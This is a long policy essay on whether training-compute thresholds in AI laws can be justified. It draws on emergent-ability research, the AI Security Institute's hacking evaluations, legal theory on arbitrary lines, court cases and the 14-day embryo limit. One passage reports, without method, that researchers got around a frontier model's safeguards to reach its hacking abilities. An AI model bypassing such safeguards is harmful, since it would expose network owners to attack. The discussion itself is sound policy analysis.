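Some abilities still appear late when researchers use a gradual score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems, models of every size stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to improve. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can register small gains, and still found the turning point.

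This is good evidence against the view that scoring explains everything, but weaker evidence for a jump. Scores climbed gradually after the turning point, so a model just past it is hardly better than one just before it. The turning point also occurs at a particular level of loss, which models of different sizes reach with different amounts of compute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists a few tasks where scores rise more sharply than this, even with partial-credit scoring. They include modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

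Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. The best-studied example involves induction heads, small parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When they form, the model's ability to learn from examples in its input improves sharply. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the training step at which such a change happens is partly random. It also found that transplanting the activity of a few such parts into a model that did not yet have an ability could make the ability appear early.

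Chance also affects comparisons between models of different sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of the same small model on artificial tasks, each from different random starting values. The copies split into those that succeeded and those that failed. As model size increased, the share that succeeded usually changed gradually, but anyone who trained only one model at each size would have seen a sudden jump at the first size where that model happened to succeed. Most published scaling curves use only one or a few models per size.

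The quantization model is a hypothesis that a language model learns a very large number of separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, so its overall loss falls smoothly. If that is right, a dangerous skill could appear abruptly without visibly changing the total. Smooth scaling laws therefore don't prove that danger rises smoothly.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, produces yet another curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tracked the share of 1,000 held-out problems that models solved as this stage went on. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the share followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. The curve has no break, but a legislature might want to put a threshold in its steep middle. The researchers fitted the curve, including its midpoint, to each set of training methods, so it does not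 identify a level of compute that applies to all models.

### Hacking and biological skills

Most of these experiments used arithmetic, exam questions or artificial puzzles. Among the abilities that worry legislators, hacking has the best public measurements. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models security tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of task that the leading models could complete four times out of five doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using different tasks and a lower success requirement.

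That looks like rapid but steady growth. Then in April 2026 two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed far above the trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes their results as "some of the largest jumps" since its testing began. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its tests also had few tasks hard enough to measure further gains. Only six were eight hours or longer, and both models solved nearly all of them.

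None of this shows a jump at a particular amount of training compute, which is the measure the laws use. AISI arranges its results by release date, and models released months apart differ in data, training methods and size as well as in compute. After a later version of Mythos Preview did better still, AISI remarked that large jumps do not always need a new release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability scale and assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with better methods shifting the line upwards. It warns, however, that the true relationship may not be straight. It also found too few frontier models at widely different levels of compute to check whether better methods help large training runs more than small ones.

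There is even less evidence on biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at working out why an experiment failed. This doesn't show whether capability jumped, because a score rising at a constant rate would also eventually pass the experts' level.

### When a gradual gain in ability makes a sudden difference

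"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) criticises all-or-nothing scoring and argues that the underlying skill improves smoothly and so, in principle, predictably. But all-or-nothing scoring may sometimes be the right way to assess harm, because an attack that fails at the last step may do little damage. A smooth improvement in skill therefore need not produce a smooth increase in harm.

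AISI tested models on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from the first look around to full control. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. That is a large improvement but not a change of kind. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over the whole network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of it did so in 6 of 10.

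If every step were equally hard and independent of the rest, a model would need 96.3 percent reliability per step to finish the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and 98.4 percent to finish it in 6 of 10. A gain of about two percentage points in reliability per step would thus double the number of successful attacks. In real attacks, some steps are harder than others and a model can get stuck at one of them, and ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. But the calculation shows how a modest gain in skill can produce a large gain in results when an attack has many steps.

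Several things make the step less sharp. Attackers can try again, and a method that works once in a hundred attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries. Someone who can easily retry becomes dangerous well before the model is reliable. Retrying is harder where failed attempts raise an alarm, but AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A partial attack can also do harm, for instance if the intruder copies customer records along the way. Targets also differ in how well they are defended, so the same gain in skill won't make all of them vulnerable at once. Over thousands of targets, total harm would probably rise more gradually than harm to any one of them, unless many shared the same weakness.

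The step also depends on how many tokens a model can process when it is used. In AISI's tests, models got further through the network when AISI allowed them more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. A model might therefore fail for an attacker with a small budget but succeed for one who can pay for more tokens, even though its training compute is the same.

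### Where a jump would fall

Even if some jumps are real, and one of them is in an ability dangerous enough to regulate, a legislature would still have to choose a threshold, and the known cases suggest that the right one would differ between developers. In an arithmetic test examined by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 began to succeed at about 2×10^22 training operations and LaMDA at about 10^23. A threshold at the lower figure would have covered LaMDA models that could not do the arithmetic. Raising it to the higher figure would have exempted those models, but also a GPT-3 model that could do it.

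Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in ability. Chinchilla and an earlier model, Gopher, used about the same compute, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that it did better on a large range of tests. A model trained with more compute can also lack an ability that a model trained with less compute has. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA, which were larger and trained with more compute, stayed close to chance. Wei and colleagues thought better data and differences in design might be the reason, but nobody had trained the models needed to separate the two.

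Jumps can also appear in smaller models once developers know what to aim for. Training a model to follow written instructions at first helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Du and colleagues showed that the level of loss they identified held across model sizes only when the training text, the method of splitting it into tokens and the model design stayed the same, so a regulator could not apply their figure of 2.2 to a developer with different data.

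A fixed threshold could still be well placed for a while. If the leading developers used similar data and methods, a dangerous ability might appear in all their models within a narrow range of compute. A threshold just below that range would be better justified than one chosen with reference to the largest model of the day. But as training methods improve, developers reach the same ability with less compute, and the range falls below the threshold in the statute. A threshold meant to mark a jump in harm would also have to account for changes in defenses, since a company that repairs its network makes an attack by the same model less likely to succeed.

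## When a law may draw an arbitrary line

Researchers have found no fixed amount of compute at which dangerous abilities reliably appear, so a legislature that wants to regulate only the most capable models has to choose an arbitrary threshold. Legislators do the same when they set voting ages and speed limits, and judges and philosophers have long defended the practice. Their arguments are better at justifying the use of such a line than at showing where it should go or why all of a law's duties should begin at that point.

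### Why a line has to fall somewhere

The general defence has four steps:

1. Some cases need different treatment from others.
2. The cases lie on a continuum, with no natural break between those that need the treatment and those that do not.
3. A law that treats the two ends of the continuum differently must therefore change its treatment somewhere in between.
4. Wherever the treatment changes, the cases just on either side will be almost identical.

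If this is right, two near-identical models on opposite sides of 10^26 operations are no evidence that California chose the wrong number, because any other threshold would also separate some near-identical models. A critic would have to show that many models well above the threshold don't need the duties, or that many well below it do.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the best-known statement of this defence in a dissent about a mortgage tax. Kentucky charged 20 cents per $100 of debt to record a mortgage, but exempted loans that fell due within five years. A utility company that had issued $18.8 million in thirty-year bonds paid under protest and sued. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the company by five votes to four in *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that two loans could be identical except that one ran for 60 months and the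 other for 59, and only the longer one would be taxed.

Holmes replied that the law has to draw a line somewhere between night and day, and between childhood and maturity. Viewed alone, any such line looks arbitrary and could as well lie a little to one side. But since there is no logical or mathematical way to fix it precisely, Holmes thought courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark."

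Justice Louis Brandeis, who also dissented, listed cutoffs that the Court had already upheld. One inspection law covered mines with six workers but not five, and a fire-inspection law covered hotels with 50 rooms but not 49. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, an heir who received $10,001 kept about $99 less than one who received $10,000. Brandeis also traced how Kentucky arrived at five years. A tax commission proposed three, the House changed it to five, and the Senate changed it back to three before accepting five. He took this as proof that the legislators had exercised judgment, but it is equally good evidence that they could easily have chosen a different number.

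The idea is much older than American constitutional law. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas distinguished two ways in which human law derives from moral principle. Some laws follow as conclusions, as a ban on killing follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others settle a matter that the principle leaves open, which Aquinas called *determinatio*. For example, justice requires a community to punish wrongdoers but does not fix the sentence. Aquinas compared the legislator to a builder who must give the general idea of a house a particular shape. John Finnis, a legal philosopher who revived the idea in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), uses the example of an architect commissioned to design a hospital. The doors must be tall enough for people to walk through, but the commission does not determine their exact height.

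Aquinas added that a rule of the second sort has only the force of human law. A compute threshold fits this description. The principle that developers should take more care with more dangerous models does not contain the number 10^26. That number binds developers only because a legislature enacted it, so the legislature can replace it without giving up the principle.

The first step of the defence is an assumption that needs evidence. Tests of hacking ability support it, since some models can now take over a simulated company network and most cannot. The defence also assumes that the legislature has picked a suitable quantity to measure, and the need to draw a line somewhere does not show that training compute is suitable.

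### Rules and standards

A legislature could avoid choosing a number by requiring precautions for any model that poses an "unreasonable risk". Lawyers call this a standard, meaning that a court or an official decides after the event what the law requires. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, sets the requirement in advance. Under a standard, someone still has to decide which side of the line each model falls on, but does so later and with more facts.

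The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) and later essays that no legal system could do without vague standards, and that replacing one with a precise rule can make a law more arbitrary. English law makes it a crime to neglect a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. Parliament could instead set an exact age below which no parent may leave a child at home alone. That rule would be clearer, but it would convict a careful parent who left a sensible child just under the age and acquit a careless parent who left a vulnerable child just over it. A precise compute threshold has the same defect, since it can cover a safe model just above the line and miss a dangerous one just below it.

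Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards: An Economic Analysis* (1992) weighs this loss of accuracy against the cost of running the law. A rule costs more to write than a standard, because the legislature has to work out its content beforehand, but it costs less to use. Under a standard, everyone affected has to predict how an official will apply it, and the official then has to investigate each case. Rules are therefore cheaper when the same question comes up often, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

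Developers release only a few dozen very large models a year and no two are alike, so on these grounds a standard might favor frontier AI better than a rule would. But many more people would have to find out whether a standard covered them, including university laboratories, small companies and anyone who adapts an existing model. With a compute threshold, nearly all of them can see from a rough estimate that they are far below 10^26 and need not check further.

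Lawmakers can also use a rule to decide who has duties and a standard to decide what those duties are. SB 53, for example, uses a count of operations to determine which developers it covers, but has large developers write their own risk frameworks. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends a similar division, in which the threshold triggers closer examination "rather than an end in and of itself." A flexible standard above the line reduces the burden on developers whose harmless models are covered by mistake, but it doesn't help catch dangerous models below the line.

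### Kolber's objection to sudden steps

Adam Kolber, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, has made the most serious objection to the general defence. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014) and later articles, he calls a legal relationship smooth if a gradual change in the facts gradually changes the legal result, and bumpy if it sometimes changes the result dramatically and sometimes not at all. A compute threshold is bumpy because the duties stay at zero as training compute rises from 10^24 to 10^26, appear all at once, and then stay the same however much larger the model becomes.

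This challenges the third step of the defence. A law that treats the two ends of a continuum differently must change its treatment somewhere, but it could do so gradually. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber 2021) gives the example of reckless killing, which many American states treat as manslaughter if the recklessness was ordinary and as murder if it was extreme. Recklessness varies by degrees, so a jury that misjudges it slightly can add many years to a sentence. If the sentence rose gradually with recklessness, the same misjudgment would add only a little. Eisenberg observes in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* that criminal law is full of such jumps, so the problem is not unique to AI.

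Kolber (2016) points out in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* that both rules and standards can have either smooth or sudden effects. For example, an income tax whose rate rises with each extra dollar is a precise rule with a smooth effect, while the distinction between ordinary and extreme recklessness is a vague standard with a sudden effect.

Sutherland, writing for the majority in the Kentucky case, had already made a version of this objection. He accepted that the state could charge short loans proportionately less than long ones, and objected only to exempting them completely. Other states had graduated taxes. South Dakota charged 10 cents per $100 for each year of the loan, up to 50 cents, and Oklahoma's rate rose in stages from 2 cents for loans of under two years to 10 cents for loans of five years or more. Holmes's argument that a line must fall somewhere does not meet this objection,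 because Kentucky could also have spread the change over several years. Brandeis noted that even these taxes were imperfect, since the longest loans still paid less for each year, but that is a much smaller unfairness than taxing some loans in full and exempting others.

A sudden step therefore needs its own justification. One justification is that some duties are indivisible, such as reporting a serious incident to the state, where a partial report would be of little use. Another is that a threshold requires less measurement. If duties rose with every additional operation, every developer would need an accurate count, whereas a threshold requires one only from developers close to it. Neither reason covers every duty in the current laws. A legislature could scale the hours of testing or the depth of an audit to the size of the model, so Kolber's objection still applies to those duties. Tiers,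 discussed later with other ways of softening a threshold, are a compromise between a single step and a continuous scale.

Kolber also criticises people who choose cutoffs without knowing what will follow from them, which he calls drawing lines in the dark. Suppose a hundred women stand in order of height and someone has to mark where the tall ones begin. That person needs to know whether the purpose is, for example, reaching a high shelf or playing professional basketball. According to Kolber, judges draw lines in the dark when they borrow a line from another jurisdiction without checking whether it had the same consequences there. Illinois legislators did something similar when they copied California's 10^26 cutoff, which was chosen for publishing a report, and attached a yearly independent audit to it. The number may still suit both laws.

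### The best cutoff in an invented example

Kolber suggests choosing a cutoff by predicting the effects of drawing the line in different places. A simple model shows what a legislature would need to know to set a compute cutoff this way. All the inputs below are invented.

Let x be the logarithm of training compute to base 10, so that x = 25 means 10^25 operations, and let the probability that a model is dangerous be

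p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3(x − 26.5)))

This is an S-shaped curve. The probability is about 1 percent at 10^25 operations, 18 percent at 10^26 and 82 percent at 10^27, and nothing jumps anywhere. Suppose that the legal duties cost $2 million per model, and that they avert $200 million of harm if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is not. In millions of dollars, the expected gain from applying the duties to a model is 200p(x) − 2. This is positive whenever p is above 1 percent, so the best cutoff is where p equals 1 percent:

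x* = 26.5 − ln(99)/3 ≈ 24.97

The best cutoff is about 9.3×10^24 operations, which is close to the European threshold only because of the inputs. It lies far below the steep part of the curve because, when the harm is a hundred times the cost of the duties, it is worth regulating models that are almost certainly safe.

In the model, danger rises smoothly, yet the best policy is a sudden step, because the duties come as a single package that is either worth its cost or not. This also partly answers Kolber. If developers could spend any amount on safety, the best policy would be smooth. Suppose that spending s million dollars on testing averts a share 1 − exp(−s/2) of the $200 million harm. The best amount to spend is 2 ln(100p) million dollars, which is zero where p is 1 percent, $4.6 million where p is 10 percent and $7.8 million where p is 50 percent. The duty would begin at the same amount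 of compute as before, but it would rise gradually from zero.

To find the cost of a misplaced step, suppose that developers train 20 models for every tenfold range of compute, spread evenly on the logarithmic scale. If the cutoff is too high by d orders of magnitude, the law forgoes the gain on every model between x* and x* + d:

Loss = 20 × ∫ (200p(x) − 2) dx, taken from x* to x* + d

If the cutoff is too low, the loss is the money wasted on models for which the duties cost more than they avert.

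| Position of the cutoff | Loss compared with the best cutoff |
|---|---|
| One order of magnitude too low | $27 million |
| 0.1 orders too low | $0.54 million |
| Exactly 10^25 (0.03 orders too high) | $0.06 million |
| 0.1 orders too high | $0.66 million |
| One order of magnitude too high | $193 million |

An error of 0.1 orders of magnitude changes the number of operations by about 25%, but it costs very little because it barely matters whether the duties apply to the models it puts on the wrong side. Close to the best cutoff, the loss is roughly 59d² million dollars, where d is the error in orders of magnitude, so halving a small error cuts the loss to a quarter. Rounding the cutoff to 10^25 costs about $60,000 in total, which is probably worth paying for a number people can remember.

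A cutoff ten times too high costs almost 300 times as much as one that is a quarter too high, because it exempts models on the steeper part of the curve. A cutoff ten times too low costs much less, since it wastes at most $2 million on each of 20 models. This asymmetry depends on the duties costing little compared with the harm they prevent, so a costly licence could reverse it.

The best cutoff is also sensitive to inputs that nobody has measured:

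| Change to the inputs | Best cutoff (operations) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3×10^24 |
| Danger reaches 50 percent at x = 27.5 instead of 26.5 | 9.3×10^25 |
| Duties cost $20 million instead of $2 million | 5.9×10^25 |
| Duties avert $2 billion instead of $200 million | 1.6×10^24 |
| The curve is half as steep (1.5 in place of 3) | 2.7×10^23 |

These cutoffs differ by a factor of more than 300. The steepness of the curve has the largest effect, because it determines how many fairly small models have a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Such rare cases are the hardest to learn about from tests on a few leading models. A legislature therefore needs little evidence to choose 10^25 over 1.2×10^25, but a great deal to choose 10^25 over 10^26. Holmes's test allows the first choice, but the need to draw a line somewhere doesn't justify the second, which depends on how dangerous models are and how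 well the duties work.

The example favors compute thresholds because it assumes that the chance of danger depends on compute alone and that developers do not change their models to stay below the line.

### What courts require of a cutoff

American courts require very little justification for the lines that legislatures draw in economic regulation. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* Congress had required cable television systems to obtain a local franchise, but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership. Companies that linked separately owned buildings by wire complained that the distinction made no sense. When an appeals court told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to justify it, the FCC replied that it knew of no policy reason beyond those that one of the judges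 had suggested.

The Supreme Court upheld the exemption anyway. Under rational-basis review, courts uphold a distinction if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could justify it. That justification need not be the one Congress had in mind, and it may be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data." The Court added that judges should be especially reluctant to interfere where a legislature has to draw a line. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but called the test "tantamount to no review at all."

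The state compute thresholds would almost certainly pass this test, since a legislature can easily conceive that larger models are more dangerous. A stricter test applies to laws that burden fundamental rights such as free speech. The cable companies also raised a speech argument, which the Court left for the lower court to consider. AI developers who object to publishing risk frameworks could try a similar argument, but it would mainly challenge the duty to publish rather than the 10^26 threshold.

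An agency has to do more than a legislature, because it must explain its choice at the time. The closest precedent for a compute threshold is probably the D.C. Circuit's *MCI WrldCom Inc v. FCC* (2001). The FCC wanted to relax price controls on local telephone companies wherever they faced enough competition, but it lacked verifiable data on their rivals' revenues and facilities. As a proxy, it counted the wire centres (buildings where a telephone company's lines come together) in which rivals had installed their own equipment. For one type of service, a company gained some freedom over prices in a metropolitan area once rivals had equipment in 15 percent of its wire centres there, and much more freedom at 50 percent.

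Long-distance carriers, which paid the local companies for access to their lines, argued that installed equipment was a poor proxy for competition. The FCC conceded that setting such thresholds "is not an exact science", but it had studied several local markets to see how much competition accompanied a given amount of equipment. It had also set higher thresholds where relaxing the controls too early would do more damage. The D.C. Circuit found the proxy reasonable and the FCC's explanation sufficient.

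An agency defending a compute threshold could make the same case, because the number of operations used to train a model is easier to verify than the danger it poses. But the agency would need evidence comparable to the FCC's market studies, such as tests of models on both sides of the proposed line. A proxy that satisfies a court can still turn out to be a bad one. In 2012 the FCC suspended the telephone thresholds after concluding that they did not reflect competition accurately.

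European Union law sets a stricter standard for the legislature. The legislature must have an objective justification for treating comparable situations differently (the principle of equal treatment), and its measures must be suitable for their aim and no more burdensome than necessary (the principle of proportionality). The steelmaker Arcelor invoked equal treatment to challenge the EU's emissions-trading scheme, which covered steel plants but not the chemical and non-ferrous metal industries. Arcelor pointed out that its competitors in those industries also emitted greenhouse gases, according to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

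In *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), the European Court of Justice accepted that the steel, chemical and non-ferrous metal industries were comparable, since they all emitted the gases that the EU's emissions trading scheme was meant to reduce. The EU therefore had to justify including steel but not the other two. The Court considered that the chemical industry had around 34,000 installations, which would have made a new and complicated scheme much harder to run. It also compared carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, when the non-ferrous metal industry emitted about 16 million tonnes and steel about 175 million. The Court held that the EU could begin with a limited scope and extend it step by step, provided that it relied on objective criteria and reviewed the scope at reasonable intervals.

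Providers who challenged the 10^25 threshold would face the same broad discretion. Their better argument would probably be that the threshold is out of date. A number that was reasonable in 2023 could become hard to defend if the EU kept it while the facts behind it changed.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

For more than thirty years, British law has drawn a fiat line in the continuous development of the human embryo. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament enacted the limit in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

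The limit is partly based on biology. At about 14 or 15 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the future line from head to tail. Before then the embryo has no trace of a nervous system. It can also still split into identical twins, so some people think it is not yet a definite individual. The 1990 Act forbids keeping an embryo after the streak appears, and it treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, even if it has not.

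The Warnock committee could have chosen a limit other than 14 days for embryo research. Professional bodies had proposed alternatives, including the end of implantation (a few days earlier) and day 17, when the nervous system begins to form. The committee acknowledged that no single stage of development was the obvious limit, but thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety." Warnock defended counting days on practical grounds. Embryos develop at different speeds, and scientists could argue about whether an embryo had reached a given stage, but everyone can count to 14. She accepted that a slightly different number would have done as well, as long as the limit was definite and one that researchers could follow and the public could trust.

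For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep one alive there for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 and 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to change it soon followed. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on longer experiments in 2021. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in late 2024.

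Supporters of a 28-day limit argue that many birth defects and miscarriages originate in the third and fourth weeks, a period scientists can currently study little of. Opponents reply that a limit isn't real if it moves as soon as it starts to constrain research. Warnock was wary of an extension. She had long argued that only a fixed barrier can stop a slide from acceptable to unacceptable research, and she feared that reopening the question would give opponents of all embryo research a chance to restrict it further.

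The American compute thresholds have a similar history. The number 10^26 was easy to accept while no known model exceeded it, and the pressure to change it has grown since. But two differences weaken the comparison. Nobody has found a point on the compute scale that justifies 10^26 even partly, as the primitive streak does for the 14-day limit. The 14-day limit also keeps its meaning over time because embryos develop on much the same schedule every decade. AI developers, however, need less compute each year to reach a given ability, so more and more capable models fall below a threshold fixed at 10^26.

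New techniques can create gaps even in the embryo limit. Scientists can now assemble stem cells into structures that closely resemble early embryos. Because no egg is fertilised, there is no day to count from, and some of these structures begin at a stage that an ordinary embryo takes days to reach. Regulators have had to consider separate rules for them. An AI law based on training compute would have the same kind of gap if a developer produced a dangerous ability without a large training run.

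### Regulation without a published line

A 2026 executive order in the United States shows how regulation can work when officials decide case by case. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and it called for voluntary government review of "covered frontier models". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the order lets the government classify the tests that determine which models are covered, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

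Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials had reportedly heard from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave access to their full hacking abilities.

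The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models, and that nobody outside the government could tell why officials had singled out Anthropic. The legal basis was also doubtful, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had told companies in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

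On 26 June the department exempted a group of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners, at the government's request. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department withdrew the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. OpenAI received approval for a wider release in July, and the government completed its review system in early August but did not publish it.

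Technology-policy specialist Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single step does. A company that has seen a competitor lose its product overnight is unlikely to treat a government request as voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. In October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic questions that remained unsettled, including which models the system covers and who has access to the rules.

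Holmes allowed for lines "gradually picked out by successive decisions", and courts often make a vague standard more definite this way. But this works only if people can read the decisions and the reasons for them. Developers preparing new models in July 2026 knew that the government had acted against Mythos and Fable, but they could not find out which ability or weakness had been decisive, or whether a slightly less capable model would have been treated the same way.

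Such a decision is arbitrary in a different sense from a round-number threshold. Anyone can check whether a model has passed 10^26 operations, and an official who dislikes a company cannot change the answer. Conner warns that under the unpublished system, an administration could hold back one company's model and clear a rival's for political reasons, and outsiders could not tell. There is no proof that this happened to Anthropic, but the company was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, and nobody could dispel the suspicion because the system was secret.

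A compute threshold would not have solved the problem officials faced in June. Counting training operations cannot reveal that someone has found a way around a model's safeguards, and a government may need to act within days when that happens. Conner accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and wants Congress to attach disclosure and court review to that power. A published standard, with reasons and a right of appeal, could therefore fix much of what went wrong, even if the law contained no numerical threshold.

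A numerical threshold would help determine which developers should expect government scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials keep their most sensitive tests secret but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face review. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could publish a formal export control once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Either approach would let smaller developers find out whether the system applied to them and leave officials free to judge individual models.

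## How well training compute picks out dangerous models

A published threshold lets developers work out for themselves whether a law covers them, but the public benefits only if the models above the threshold are mostly the ones that could do serious harm. Training compute is a good way to separate the largest models from the great majority, which are far smaller, but a much worse way to distinguish among the leading models. Some of the best models of 2026 apparently fell below the American threshold.

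### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, name six features that make training compute useful to a regulator. The most important is that it tracks risk, though only indirectly. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, which raises risk in two ways. First, many skills have harmful uses as well as good ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Second, people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more damage.

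Training compute is also easy to calculate. An Nvidia A100, a chip many developers have used for training, performs up to 3.12×10^14 operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so a real run would need more chips or more time, but the developer could still work out the total from its records.

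Developers can predict a model's total training compute before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a powerful model before it exists, whereas tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is a model to test.

Outsiders can roughly check a developer's figure for training compute. A cloud company that rents out 1,000 A100s for 30 days knows, without seeing the customer's data or code, that the customer can't have performed more than about 8×10^23 operations on them. But the company may not know whether the customer trained one model or several, and when a developer uses its own data centres, there is no cloud company that can check the figure.

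A developer also cannot easily evade a compute threshold by training less, because with the same methods, a model trained on less compute will generally be weaker and so less risky. A threshold based on parameter count would be much easier to evade. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters.

Finally, compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and university laboratories. At an illustrative price of $1 per chip-hour, running ten thousand A100s for a year would cost about $88 million.

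Heim and Koessler accept that other measures track danger more closely than training compute does, but they argue that a regulator can't use those measures early or cheaply enough to decide which models to look at.

| Measure | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Known before training and cheap to calculate | A crude guide to ability and a cruder one to risk |
| Effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) | Closer to ability | Hard to measure |
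| Tests of ability | Closer to risk | Need a finished or nearly finished model |
| Number of users | Shows how far a failure could spread | Unknown before release |

### A first filter

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold should attract attention, and tests should then determine what precautions it needs. In their view, the threshold is meant to let regulators see what is coming and make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. A law could also require some precautions immediately, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they were unnecessary.

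When a compute threshold only selects models for further testing, missing a dangerous model is a much more serious error than selecting a harmless one. Suppose that ten of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the threshold selects 50 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. Testing can clear the 42 harmless models it selected, but the two dangerous models it missed will go untested unless the law has some other way of bringing them in.

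Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found in August that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on Astra while strengthening security. The threshold was based on Astra's capabilities, and a count of training operations could have shown only that the model was worth testing.

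### Hooker's objection

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's 2024 essay "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy". Hooker then led the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian model developer, and the company also made the case to policymakers in a separate paper. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so current thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. In Ansari's summary of the argument, the relationship is neither stable nor monotonic, so a model trained with more compute may be less risky than one trained with less.

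Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges the purpose of thresholds. If compute is used only to select models for a closer look, it doesn't have to rank them correctly.

The two sides are partly talking about different comparisons. Nobody seriously doubts that a leading language model is more capable than one trained with a millionth of the compute. The doubt concerns models close to the threshold, whose compute differs by a factor of two or ten. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let x be the logarithm of a model's training compute to base 10, and suppose that its ability is

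a = x + e

where e stands for everything else that affects ability, such as the quality of the data and the training methods. Suppose that e varies independently between models, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model one standard deviation better than average then performs as if it had about three times as much compute. If two models differ by d orders of magnitude in compute, the chance that the one with less compute is the more capable is

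P = Φ(−d / (0.5 × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Difference in training compute | Chance that the model with less compute is more capable |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 34% |
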